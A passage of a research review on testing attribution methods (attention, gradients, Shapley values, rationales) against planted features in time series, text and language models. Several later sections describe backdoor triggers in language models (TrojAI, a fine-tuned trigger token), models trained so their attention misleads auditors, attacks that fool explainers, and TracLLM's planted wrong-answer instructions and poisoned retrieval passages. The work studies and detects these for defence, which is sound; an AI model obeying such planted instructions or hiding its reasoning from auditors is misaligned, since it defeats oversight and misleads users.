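4. Spread the size of each Shapley value evenly over the steps in its segment.

The weakness of ShapeX is that its first stage learns shapelets from the data's labels, not from the classifier's outputs. In planted data, the label depends on the motif, so a method can find the motif without using the classifier. ShapeX uses the classifier only in the third stage, to determine how much credit each segment gets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CoLaX, which builds on ShapeX. They say its patterns may miss features that only the classifier uses, including spurious ones.

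ShapeX's scores are consistent with this concern. On the motif-count data with tall motifs, its AUPRC is between 0.81 and 0.82 for four classifiers (a transformer, a convolutional network, an LSTM and MultiRocket). *ShapeX* attributes this stability to robust explanations, but the scores could also be stable because they come mostly from the segments, which don't depend on the classifier. A direct check would be to plant two cues, train a separate classifier to use each, and see whether the map differs between the two classifiers.

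CoLaX also takes into account the context in which a motif appears. A spike in a heartbeat record may mean something different during exercise than at rest, so a second branch of the explainer summarizes the whole record and adjusts the weight of each pattern before the explainer chooses segments. Zhang and colleagues found that using the same weights for all records lowered the average AUPRC over four datasets with planted features from 0.89 to 0.64.

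### Classifiers and decoders built to be readable

Instead of explaining a finished model, a developer can build one whose calculations are easy to divide up. TimeSliver cuts the record into overlapping windows. For window $k$, a convolution produces features $Q_{kj}$, and a simple count gives $Z_{ki}$, the share of the window's readings that fall in value range $i$. The classifier combines them across all windows:

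$$P_{ij}=\sum_k Z_{ki}Q_{kj}$$

A linear layer turns $P$ into the class scores. With $w_{ij}$ as the weights for one class and $b$ as a constant, the score for that class is

$$S=b+\sum_k\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}Z_{ki}Q_{kj}\Bigr)$$

The term in parentheses is the exact contribution of window $k$. To compute its attributions, TimeSliver separates the positive terms from the negative ones and divides each by the largest term of the same sign in any window, so that windows with large values don't dominate. The resulting attributions no longer add up to the class score.

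TimeSliver's design affects its explanations more than its predictions. Replacing the value-range shares with a projection of the raw readings left accuracy unchanged but lowered AUPRC by an average of 17 percent over four planted datasets. On 26 real datasets, *TimeSliver* reports an average accuracy of 75.6 percent, the highest in its comparison, so readability did not reduce accuracy there. However, an engineer who already has a pump classifier would need to replace it with TimeSliver.

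Zheng and colleagues built a readable forecaster, IB-Forecast. It subtracts each channel's level and usual cycle, divides what remains into patches, and opens or closes a gate for each patch. Closed patches contribute nothing to the calculation that follows. If a gate opens with probability $p$, training charges it

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\pi}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the preferred share of open gates. With $\pi=0.2$, a gate that is always open costs 1.61 and one that is always closed costs 0.22, so it pays to open a gate only if the patch improves the forecast enough. IB-Forecast makes low-error predictions with 14 to 20 percent of the observations.

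Zheng and colleagues consider the explanation faithful by construction, given the level, scale and cycle. But the network that sets the gates takes every patch as input, so it could open the gate for one patch because of the values in another. The second patch would then affect the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

TimeSAE leaves the original model alone and learns a readable code for its inputs. It is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a record as a few active components, called concepts, and rebuilds the record from them. Each concept is active only if its value exceeds a learned threshold. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt record, the number of active concepts, and the change in the original model's output:

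$$\lVert S(x)-S(\tilde x)\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the rebuilt record. To test a concept, the experimenter switches it off, rebuilds the record and runs the model again. On FreqShapes, the full method had an AUPRC of 0.741, while an autoencoder trained only to rebuild records from few concepts had 0.521. Patterns learned from the data alone were therefore a much poorer explanation than patterns tied to the model's output.

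### Scores beside integrated gradients

*ShapeX* argues that earlier benchmarks reward methods for marking extreme values, and introduces four datasets with planted motifs to address this. The class depends on either the number or the type of motifs, and the motifs are either as tall as the background wave or taller. The table shows the AUPRC on each dataset for three explained models.

| Planted difference | Explained model | Integrated gradients | Dynamask | TimeX | TimeX++ | ShapeX |
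|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, equal height | Transformer | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| | Convolutional | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| | LSTM | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Number, taller | Transformer | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| | Convolutional | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| | LSTM | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Type, equal height | Transformer | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
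| | Convolutional | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| | LSTM | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Type, taller | Transformer | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| | Convolutional | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| | LSTM | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

TimeX and TimeX++ match or beat integrated gradients on all four datasets when the network is a transformer, but integrated gradients beats both on every dataset with the other two networks. The main text of *ShapeX* covers only the transformer, so a reader who skipped the appendix would think TimeX++ clearly improves on integrated gradients.

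*ShapeX* also notes that TimeX and TimeX++ do worse on equal-height motifs, and infers that these methods tend to mark outliers. The table only partly supports this inference. On the transformer, every method in the table, including ShapeX, does better with taller motifs. On the convolutional network, TimeX++ does worse with taller motifs when the class depends on the number of motifs.

ShapeX has the highest AUPRC in every row, but integrated gradients has a higher AUP for the convolutional network on the two motif-type datasets (0.72 and 0.65, compared with 0.51 and 0.42 for ShapeX). ShapeX has the higher AUR in these cases, with 0.67 and 0.89 compared with 0.26 and 0.37. Integrated gradients assigns its largest values to a few planted steps, whereas ShapeX spreads its values evenly over whole segments.

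CoLaX scores higher still on the transformer, with an AUPRC of 0.93 and 0.98 on the motif-number datasets and 0.72 and 0.92 on the motif-type datasets. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the older methods match those in *ShapeX* after rounding, so they don't provide an independent check of the earlier results. Zhang and colleagues caution that data built around motifs may favor methods that mark whole segments. On electrocardiograms, where the reference answer is a region chosen on medical grounds, CoLaX has only a slightly higher AUPRC than ShapeX (0.74 versus 0.72), and its AUP and AUR are lower.

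The TimeSliver paper reports its own comparison on four older datasets. In it, TimeSliver explains its own predictions, while the other methods explain those of a convolutional network, so only the data are the same.

| Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | TimeX++ | TimeSliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqSum | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
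| SeqComb-MV | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| LowVar | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

TimeX++ now ties with integrated gradients on one dataset and beats it easily on three, although the explained model is again a convolutional network. The two papers differ in data, training and settings, and neither isolates the reason for the change. The scores for integrated gradients also vary widely here, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on LowVar. These scores count only time steps, so marking the wrong channel in SeqComb-MV does not lower them.

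On real data, the developers trained new classifiers on only the steps each method ranked highest, and averaged accuracy over all cutoffs. For sleep recordings, integrated gradients scored 83.2, compared with 84.0 for TimeSliver and 74.1 for TimeX++. For animal sounds, integrated gradients scored 63.7, below the 67.9 of a random ranking, and TimeX++ scored 73.2. Because the test retrains the model, it provides only indirect evidence about the original classifier.

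Oublal and colleagues report that TimeSAE has an AUPRC of 0.741 on FreqShapes and a score of 2.12 for the effect of removing concepts. They report the same two numbers for ETTh1, a real energy dataset. This may be a reporting error, so TimeSAE's published numbers should be treated with caution. Integrated gradients has an AUPRC of 0.418 on ETTh1.

### Planted differences without a location

A mask records only where a planted feature is. Suppose healthy pumps vibrate with a period of 12 steps and faulty ones with a period of 10, throughout the record. The planted feature covers every step, so every map has perfect precision. If the faster vibration lasts only for a short burst, the mask marks the burst, but a map that finds it doesn't show whether the model reacted to the frequency, the height or the mere presence of a burst. FreqSum and FreqShapes both have this limitation. In FreqShapes,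 the mask marks the spikes, although part of the evidence is the distance between them.

The map can even mislead when it is faithful. Take a classifier that measures how strongly a record vibrates at frequency $\omega$:

$$S=\Bigl|\sum_t x_t e^{-i\omega t}\Bigr|^2$$

For a record $x_t=A\cos(\omega t)$ that contains many full cycles, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline give step $t$ a score proportional to $\cos^2(\omega t)$. The resulting map has stripes that are brightest at the crests and troughs and dark where the wave crosses zero. An engineer could easily conclude that the classifier detects extreme values.

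A trend causes a similar problem. A classifier that fits a straight line to 50 readings gives each reading a weight proportional to its distance from the middle of the record. If the readings rise steadily and are centered on zero, gradient times input assigns 78 percent of its total to the first ten and last ten readings. The rise is equally steep throughout, but a reader could take the map to show separate events at the start and end.

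One solution is to score properties of the signal instead of positions. C-SHAP (2025) splits a record into components such as trend, variance, and low and high frequencies, and computes a Shapley value for each. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the regions but describes each one by named quantities, such as its level, trend, scale and peak. To remove a quantity, GRAIL draws its value from reference records and generates a new, plausible version of the region. It averages over removal orders that keep each region's quantities together, so their scores add up to the region's score.

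The same calculation can include inputs from outside the signal. Menadjiev and colleagues examined a model that uses an electrocardiogram, age and sex to detect a thickened heart chamber. Age had the highest average score (1.66), ahead of the QRS complex, the main spike of the heartbeat (1.43). The region that cardiologists would expect ranked first in 57.5 percent of 40 cases when the calculation left out age and sex, and in 32.5 percent when it included them. A map of the signal alone would have made the model seem closer to medical practice than it was.

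Scoring such explanations is harder because there may be no mask to compare them with. Menadjiev and colleagues instead calculate the rank correlation between the importance a method assigns to each part and the change in the model's output when they remove that part. They test removal both with GRAIL's generated replacements and with a neutral filler that need not resemble real data.

| Method | Synthetic, generated | Synthetic, filler | Electrocardiogram, generated | Electrocardiogram, filler |
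|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| C-SHAP | −0.40 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

On the 30 synthetic records, changing the replacement reverses the ranking. Menadjiev and colleagues argue that the filler favors methods that use similar fillers to compute their scores. By the same reasoning, the generated replacements favor GRAIL. Menadjiev and colleagues point to the 100 electrocardiogram records, where GRAIL stays close to C-SHAP even with the filler, though the best method in that column reaches 0.52. They also found that the generator's estimates of how much real signals vary were inaccurate on the datasets where GRAIL's explanations scored best. C-SHAP's figures come from their reimplementation, since its developers released no code.

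### Manipulating predictions and explanations separately

Planted benchmarks usually test a method on records from the same generator that produced the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, instead tested records altered on purpose. They found that small changes can push a classifier to a chosen wrong class while the explanation stays on a region the attacker selected. In one example, the classifier's output for a heartbeat changes from normal to abnormal, and the TimeX++ map highlights a region that looks like a sensible reason for the new label. The result held for several datasets and explanation methods. The attacker needs full knowledge of the classifier and the explainer, which an outsider often lacks.

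A method with a high AUPRC on clean planted data can still be vulnerable to this attack, because the score is an average over ordinary records and does not show that the explanation will change when the reason for the prediction changes. A stable explanation is not evidence of a sound prediction either, although Wang and colleagues note that people often treat it as such. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to planted records and found that CoLaX's ranking of time steps barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. But they kept only the altered records for which the classifier's prediction stayed the same, whereas the attack changes the prediction and leaves the explanation the same. An experimenter could test for this with planted data by altering records at known positions until the prediction changes, then checking whether the map moves to those positions.

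## Attention weights, gradients and rationales on planted words

In text, the planted feature can be a single word, and the ground-truth mask is then a list of where that word occurs. Zhou and colleagues built such a test from 12,000 beer reviews to find out whether a classifier's attention weights point to the words it relies on. They gave the reviews random labels, as in their bird experiment, and then edited only the articles, changing each "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative.

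The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text once forward and once backward, followed by an attention layer. It labeled over 97 percent of the test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention. In the example plots, the weights on the articles stood out only from the words right next to them, or not at all.

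A harder version adds misleading articles. Zhou and colleagues cut each review in half, set the articles in one half according to the label, and changed all the articles in the other half to a single article chosen at random. They trained each classifier 11 times, and every run exceeded 97 percent accuracy. The table shows the average share of attention and its standard deviation across runs, with the share of words in brackets. The 12.6 percent is 100 percent minus the other two averages in its row.

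| Articles that predict the label | Attention on predictive articles | Attention on misleading articles | Attention on other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 ± 2.4% (7.9%) | none present | 89.7 ± 2.4% (92.1%) |
| First half only | 15.9 ± 25.7% (4.1%) | 5.9 ± 4.0% (3.8%) | 78.2 ± 24.7% (92.1%) |
| Second half only | 12.0 ± 8.4% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4 ± 16.7% (92.1%) |

When only the second half mattered, both kinds of article received about three times as much attention weight as their share of the words. On average, the attention weights distinguished articles from other words, but not the articles that mattered from those that didn't.

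The spread in the middle row is larger than the average. In the first run on those data, nearly all the attention fell on the predictive articles. A researcher who stopped there would have reported a success. One run at about 95 percent and ten at about 8 percent would give almost exactly the published average and spread. All 11 classifiers were equally accurate, so accuracy can't be used to predict which kind of attention map a trained model will produce.

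### Why attention can miss the word

The LSTM turns each word into a hidden state $h_i$ that depends on the whole review. The attention layer scores these states and averages them into one vector $c$, from which the classifier makes its prediction:

$$b_i=q\cdot\tanh(Wh_i+v),\qquad a=\text{softmax}(b),\qquad c=\sum_i a_i h_i$$

Here $q$, $W$ and $v$ are learned. If $x_j$ is the vector for word $j$, its effect on $c$ is

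$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}+\sum_i h_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The weight at the word's own position, $a_j$, multiplies only one term of the first sum. The other terms represent the word's influence through every other position.

Suppose a review has 100 words and its first article is word 4. A forward LSTM can detect the article and carry that information in every hidden state from word 4 onward, so 97 of the 100 states contain the answer. The backward LSTM can carry the same information toward the start. The attention layer can then put its weight almost anywhere without making the prediction worse, so training does little to favor the articles. This would also explain why the maps differed so much from run to run. The weights may correctly describe which hidden states went into the average, but a heat map prints them over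 the words, so readers think they show which words mattered.

Transformers mix information in the same way at every layer. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, says that attention becomes more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it harder to trace a prediction to particular inputs. One remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input reaches the top. It assumes that attention weights give the proportions in which representations mix.

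### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had been arguing about attention for two years before the beer experiment. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on text classification, question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should change the prediction.

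Jain and Wallace measured the agreement between attention and a gradient score with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the LSTMs, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the range rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This supports their hypothesis above that the LSTM bases its attention on hidden states that other words have influenced, while the heat map assigns the weights to the original words.

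"Attention is not Explanation" tested alternative attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained model frozen. In one negative film review, the original weights fell mostly on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. A search for weights as different as possible from the original that kept the output within 0.01 found a set that emphasized "was" instead. Such weights existed for many texts in every dataset. A clear exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights on positive cases did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words there are very strong evidence.

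Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The component that computes the attention weights is trained with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace replaced its output with numbers the model would never produce, chosen separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many weightings can be expected to give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, which isn't false just because another exists.

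They first tested whether the models needed attention by forcing the weights to be equal. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they excluded both, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." For the other four datasets, they also trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbors and averages the results using weights supplied from outside the network. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall.

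| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Word network, equal weights | Word network, LSTM's weights | Word network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

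The LSTM's attention weights were useful to a network that had no access to context, so they carried information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, because weights can be high on informative words even when the model gets the same evidence from other positions.

The adversary in the last column is a whole model trained to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention far from the original's:

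$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here $\hat y$ and $\alpha$ are the predictions and attention weights of the adversary $a$ and the original model $b$, TVD and KL measure the distance between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. On all four datasets, an adversary came within 0.01 of the original F1 score with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist even under their stricter rules, but found that the per-text search had exaggerated how freely the weights can vary. They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points, and for negative diabetes cases, attention varied widely between those models even without an adversary. They concluded that the answer depends on whether the user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

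Later work supports parts of both positions. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) made the same objection to hand-picked weights, but trained models whose own weights could mislead an auditor. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and sentence inference, but their attention did not differ from the original model's, so the classification results may not apply to those tasks. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compares only the part of the attention that can affect the output. By that measure, an adversary whose predictions stay close to the original's also has similar attention.

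In the beer reviews, only the planted articles carry information about the label, so a map that highlights "hops" or "malt" can't be defended as an equally good alternative explanation of how the classifier predicts it. The result shows that a model can rely almost entirely on certain words while its attention barely favors them, and it doesn't depend on trusting gradients or on inventing weights the model never produced. Zhou and colleagues consider the debate settled for these data.

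But the model in the beer test may not need attention. If nearly every hidden state contains the answer, equal weights would probably work just as well, and by Wiegreffe and Pinter's principle the dataset would then be a poor test case. An experimenter could check this by freezing the weights at equal values, and could design a planted rule that a model can't follow without learned attention. The beer reviews also can't show how often attention misleads on ordinary text, where many words carry evidence. To study ordinary text, Serrano set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and measured how the predictions changed. Removing higher weights tended to have more effect, but a gradient-based ranking often predicted the effect better than the size of the weights did.

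### Rationale models

In a rationale model, a selector reads the whole text and picks some words, called the rationale, and a classifier makes its prediction from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues ran two versions on the beer reviews. One, from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), trains the selector by reinforcement learning, in which the selector tries different choices and is rewarded for good ones. The other, from Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), replaces the yes-or-no choice about each word with a continuous approximation so that ordinary gradient training works.

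They added a penalty that kept the selected share of words close to a target $s$:

$$\lambda\left|\frac{\text{words selected in the batch}}{\text{words in the batch}}-s\right|$$

The target for how many words a model selects limits its possible precision and recall. Articles make up 7.9 percent of the words, so a model that selects 7 percent can reach a precision of 1 but a recall of at most 0.89. A model that selects 15 percent can find every article, but its precision can't exceed 0.53.

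When all articles were predictive and targets ranged from 7 to 15 percent, both versions came close to these limits, except for the continuous version at the lowest target, which tended to pick the first few words of each review but still included some articles. Every model was more than 97 percent accurate. Rationales therefore found the planted words, which attention mostly missed in the same data.

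The rationale models had more trouble with the misleading articles. Their rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but the reinforcement-learning version in particular missed some predictive ones and selected misleading ones instead. One predictive article is enough for a correct answer, so once the selector has found one, its remaining choices hardly affect its reward. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the known difficulty of reinforcement learning adds to the problem. A person reading such a rationale would reasonably conclude that both sets of articles mattered, although the classifier ignores one of them.

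A rationale guarantees that the classifier used only the selected words, but not that those words were the reason for the prediction. The selector processes the whole review and could encode its own prediction in its selection, for example by picking a comma for positive reviews and a period for negative ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this concern but did not observe it in their experiments.

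### Gradients on inserted tokens

Bastings and colleagues first confirmed that their models rely on the inserted tokens. They then tested gradient methods and LIME on all three planted rules: a single token, a token that needs another as context, and an ordered pair. They applied these methods to two kinds of model. One was BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and that developers adapt to a task after general pretraining, and the other was a bidirectional LSTM with attention.

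The main score is the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. A random ranking scores 0.10 or less. The gradient norm in the table is the length of a token's gradient vector. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Text | Planted rule | BERT, gradient norm | BERT, gradient times input | BERT, LIME | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient times input | LSTM, LIME |
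|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | Single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Long film reviews | Single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | Ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
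| Toxic comments | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The gradient norm scores at least 0.99 on seven of the nine BERT tests, while gradient times input never exceeds 0.59. For the LSTM, gradient times input finds the single token every time, and the gradient norm scores about 0.5 on all six tests with two-token rules. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let signals bypass layers.

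A score of 0.5 on a two-token rule usually means that the method found one token and missed the other. On the long reviews with ordered pairs, a developer would have to read down to rank 50 on average to find both tokens in the LSTM's gradient norms. The developer would probably notice one odd token and wrongly conclude that it alone determined the label. A test with single tokens would not reveal this weakness. For the LSTM, gradient times input has a perfect score on all three single-token tests but scores only 0.35 when the same film reviews contain a token that depends on context.

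In the dispute over attention, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with a gradient score based on the derivative with respect to the code for the word present. This score equals the absolute value of gradient times input. In tests with planted tokens, gradient times input is reliable for single words in an LSTM with attention and less reliable for combinations. A mismatch between attention weights and the gradient score is therefore some evidence against attention, particularly where single words decide the label.

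Bastings and colleagues trained only one model for each test, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary with retraining. The beer experiment gives a reason to measure that variation, at least for attention.

### One number per word, and a baseline

The gradient for a sensor reading is a single number, but a word enters a network as a vector, called its embedding, so its gradient is a vector of the same length, 768 numbers in this version of BERT. A heat map shows one number per word, and researchers have reduced the vector to that number in different ways. The gradient $(4,-3,-1)$ has length 5.1, but its mean is 0 because the positive and negative parts cancel. Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is 2 if the embedding is $(0.5,0,0)$ and −3 if it is $(0,1,0)$.

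For BERT, switching from the length to the mean lowers precision from 0.99 to about 0.4 on the single-token tests. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why mean-based gradients and integrated gradients found single planted tokens in only 12 to 13 percent of cases in an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. The mean does better for the LSTM on toxic comments, however, scoring 0.59 for a single token compared with 0.37 for the length.

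The mean probably does poorly because BERT normalizes the vector at each position before its first layer, subtracting the vector's average and dividing by its spread. Adding the same number to every component therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the components of a gradient taken before this step add up to zero, and their mean is only rounding error. Multiplying the vector by a constant hardly changes the output either, so gradient times input is also close to zero if the input vector includes the position information that BERT adds to each word.

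The published scores fit this account. It implies that BERT's output would stay constant along a path from a zero baseline to the real input, and integrated gradients with that baseline has the same nine scores as gradient times input, whether computed from the model's raw score or its probability. In the long film reviews, the mean gradient ranks the single planted token first in 41 percent of texts, yet the token's average rank is 132, so it must often rank far lower in the other texts. Rounding errors that are large for an important token but random in sign would produce this pattern. The low scores may therefore be due more to where in the network the gradient was measured than to a general weakness of gradient times input on transformers.

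Integrated gradients also needs a baseline to represent a missing word, and language has no obvious equivalent of a zero sensor reading. The table shows the method's precision for BERT on the single-token rule with three baselines, starting from the raw score.

| Baseline for each word | Film review sentences | Long film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
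| BERT's token for a hidden word | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| BERT's padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

On the long reviews, changing the baseline moves the same method's score on the same model from 0.28 to 0.99. Taking 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 makes little difference. Starting from the probability lowers the scores in the middle row to 0.48, 0.80 and 0.27. LIME's score also depends on the token used to fill the gaps. On film review sentences with a token in context, it scores 0.88 with BERT's token for unknown words and 0.62 with the token for hidden words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT handles the unknown-word token better because it still sees that token while learning the task.

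Gradients have a related problem on DNA sequences. Researchers plant motifs, short patterns that proteins bind to, in random sequences, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with the motifs of two proteins when they introduced DeepLIFT. A network reads each position as four numbers, one for each letter, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. These always add up to 1, so the data don't constrain the network's output for any other sum. A network could add $\lambda_i\left(\sum_a x_{ia}-1\right)$ to its score at position $i$ without changing its output for any real sequence, but this would add $\lambda_i$ to all four gradients there. Since $\lambda_i$ can differ between positions, it adds noise unrelated to the motif. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Interpretations of Deep Neural Networks for Genomics*, identified this source of noise and proposed subtracting the average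 of the four gradients at each position, which removes $\lambda_i$ exactly. Replacing one letter with another and measuring the change in output avoids the problem, because the four numbers still add up to 1.

### From single maps to whole datasets, and to larger models

Even a good salience map covers only one text, and a developer can't read thousands of them. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, planted a two-token rule in film review sentences, kept the five tokens with the highest BERT gradient norms in each text, and sorted the texts into three clusters. One cluster contained all 227 texts with the planted rule and no others. Clustering BERT's summary vectors worked equally well on the planted rule, but not on real reviews containing a rating, such as "3/10", that reveals the verdict. On those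 reviews, the best cluster from gradient norms had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.50, while the best cluster from the summary vectors had a precision of only 0.12. Integrated gradients did poorly on the ratings.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varied how strongly planted words predicted a restaurant rating. As the words became less predictive, their SHAP values for BERT shrank, so the values reflected the strength of the planted shortcut as well as its location.

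LSTMs and a 109-million-parameter BERT are now mainly of historical interest, and the rankings of methods on them do not reliably carry over to larger models. Serrano tested three language models with about 7 billion parameters on sentences where grammar determines which words are evidence. In "The girl who babysits the children doesn't like...", the choice between "doesn't" and "don't" depends on "girl" and "babysits", not on "children". Serrano computed attributions for the difference between the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs. The table gives the share of the preceding tokens that a reader would have to check, in order of attribution, before reaching one that is real evidence, so lower is better.

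| Model | Sentences | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Standard grammar test | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| | Written by the model | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | Standard grammar test | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| | Written by the model | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| OLMo | Standard grammar test | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| | Written by the model | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

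The gradient norm helps with Llama 2 and Mistral, although much less than it did with BERT, and is close to useless with OLMo. The standard test sentences are grammatical but odd in meaning, so Serrano had the models write more natural ones to check whether the oddness affected the results. The new sentences did not change which method looked best for Llama 2 or Mistral, or the conclusion that neither method works for OLMo. Nobody planted the evidence in these sentences, but it is still known, because the rules of grammar determine which words count as evidence.

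Methods that remove words have done better on a planted trigger. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to respond to a trigger token and compared five attribution methods on two versions of it. The two best methods on both versions were removing one token at a time and sampling Shapley values. Methods that fit a linear approximation to the model, such as LIME, did worse because the planted behavior isn't linear. Shapley sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods.

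Other recent comparisons use ordinary text and perturbation tests, which provide weaker evidence about whether a method finds the true cause. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 60 failures of language models on realistic benchmarks. Altering the tokens ranked highest by relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the layers, corrected every failure, while altering those ranked highest by plain gradients corrected 96.7 percent. *ICE* (2026) finds that attention beats gradients on short film reviews but performs about equally on long ones. Its results also depend on how the test removes words. For a Llama 3.2 model on sentence inference, attention's success rate was 86.4 percent when the test deleted words and 42.6 percent when it replaced them with other text.

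The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a large language model in which a planted trigger word received high attention in the layer and head examined. Periods and the fixed tokens that format the chat also received high attention, whether or not the trigger was present, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to distinguish it from these other tokens.

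Attention-based explanations also depend on which heads are used. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that a name predicted the verdict, then intervened on parts of a language model to find which carried the effect. Early layers enriched the representation of the name, and certain later heads attended to the name and changed the prediction. An attribution method that uses only heads with a direct effect on the output separated planted names from other words better than the other methods compared. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, likewise found simple averages over heads unreliable. They learn a weight for each head by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect.

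## Tracing a planted passage in a prompt or a planted fault in an agent's record

When a generative language model writes a paragraph about an 18,000-word document, a single sentence in the document may determine the paragraph's content. To test whether a method can find such a sentence, experimenters plant a passage instead of a word. A list of the passages that contain planted text replaces the ground-truth mask.

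A written response also has to become a number before a method can explain it. The usual choice is the probability that the model would write the same response $R$, given the context $C$ and the question $Q$:

$$p(R\mid C,Q)=\prod_j p(r_j\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

Each sentence or passage then gets a score for its contribution to this probability.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of test. In the first, they inserted an instruction in several random places in a long document, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. In the second, they added false passages to a database from which a search step retrieves 50 passages for the model to read.

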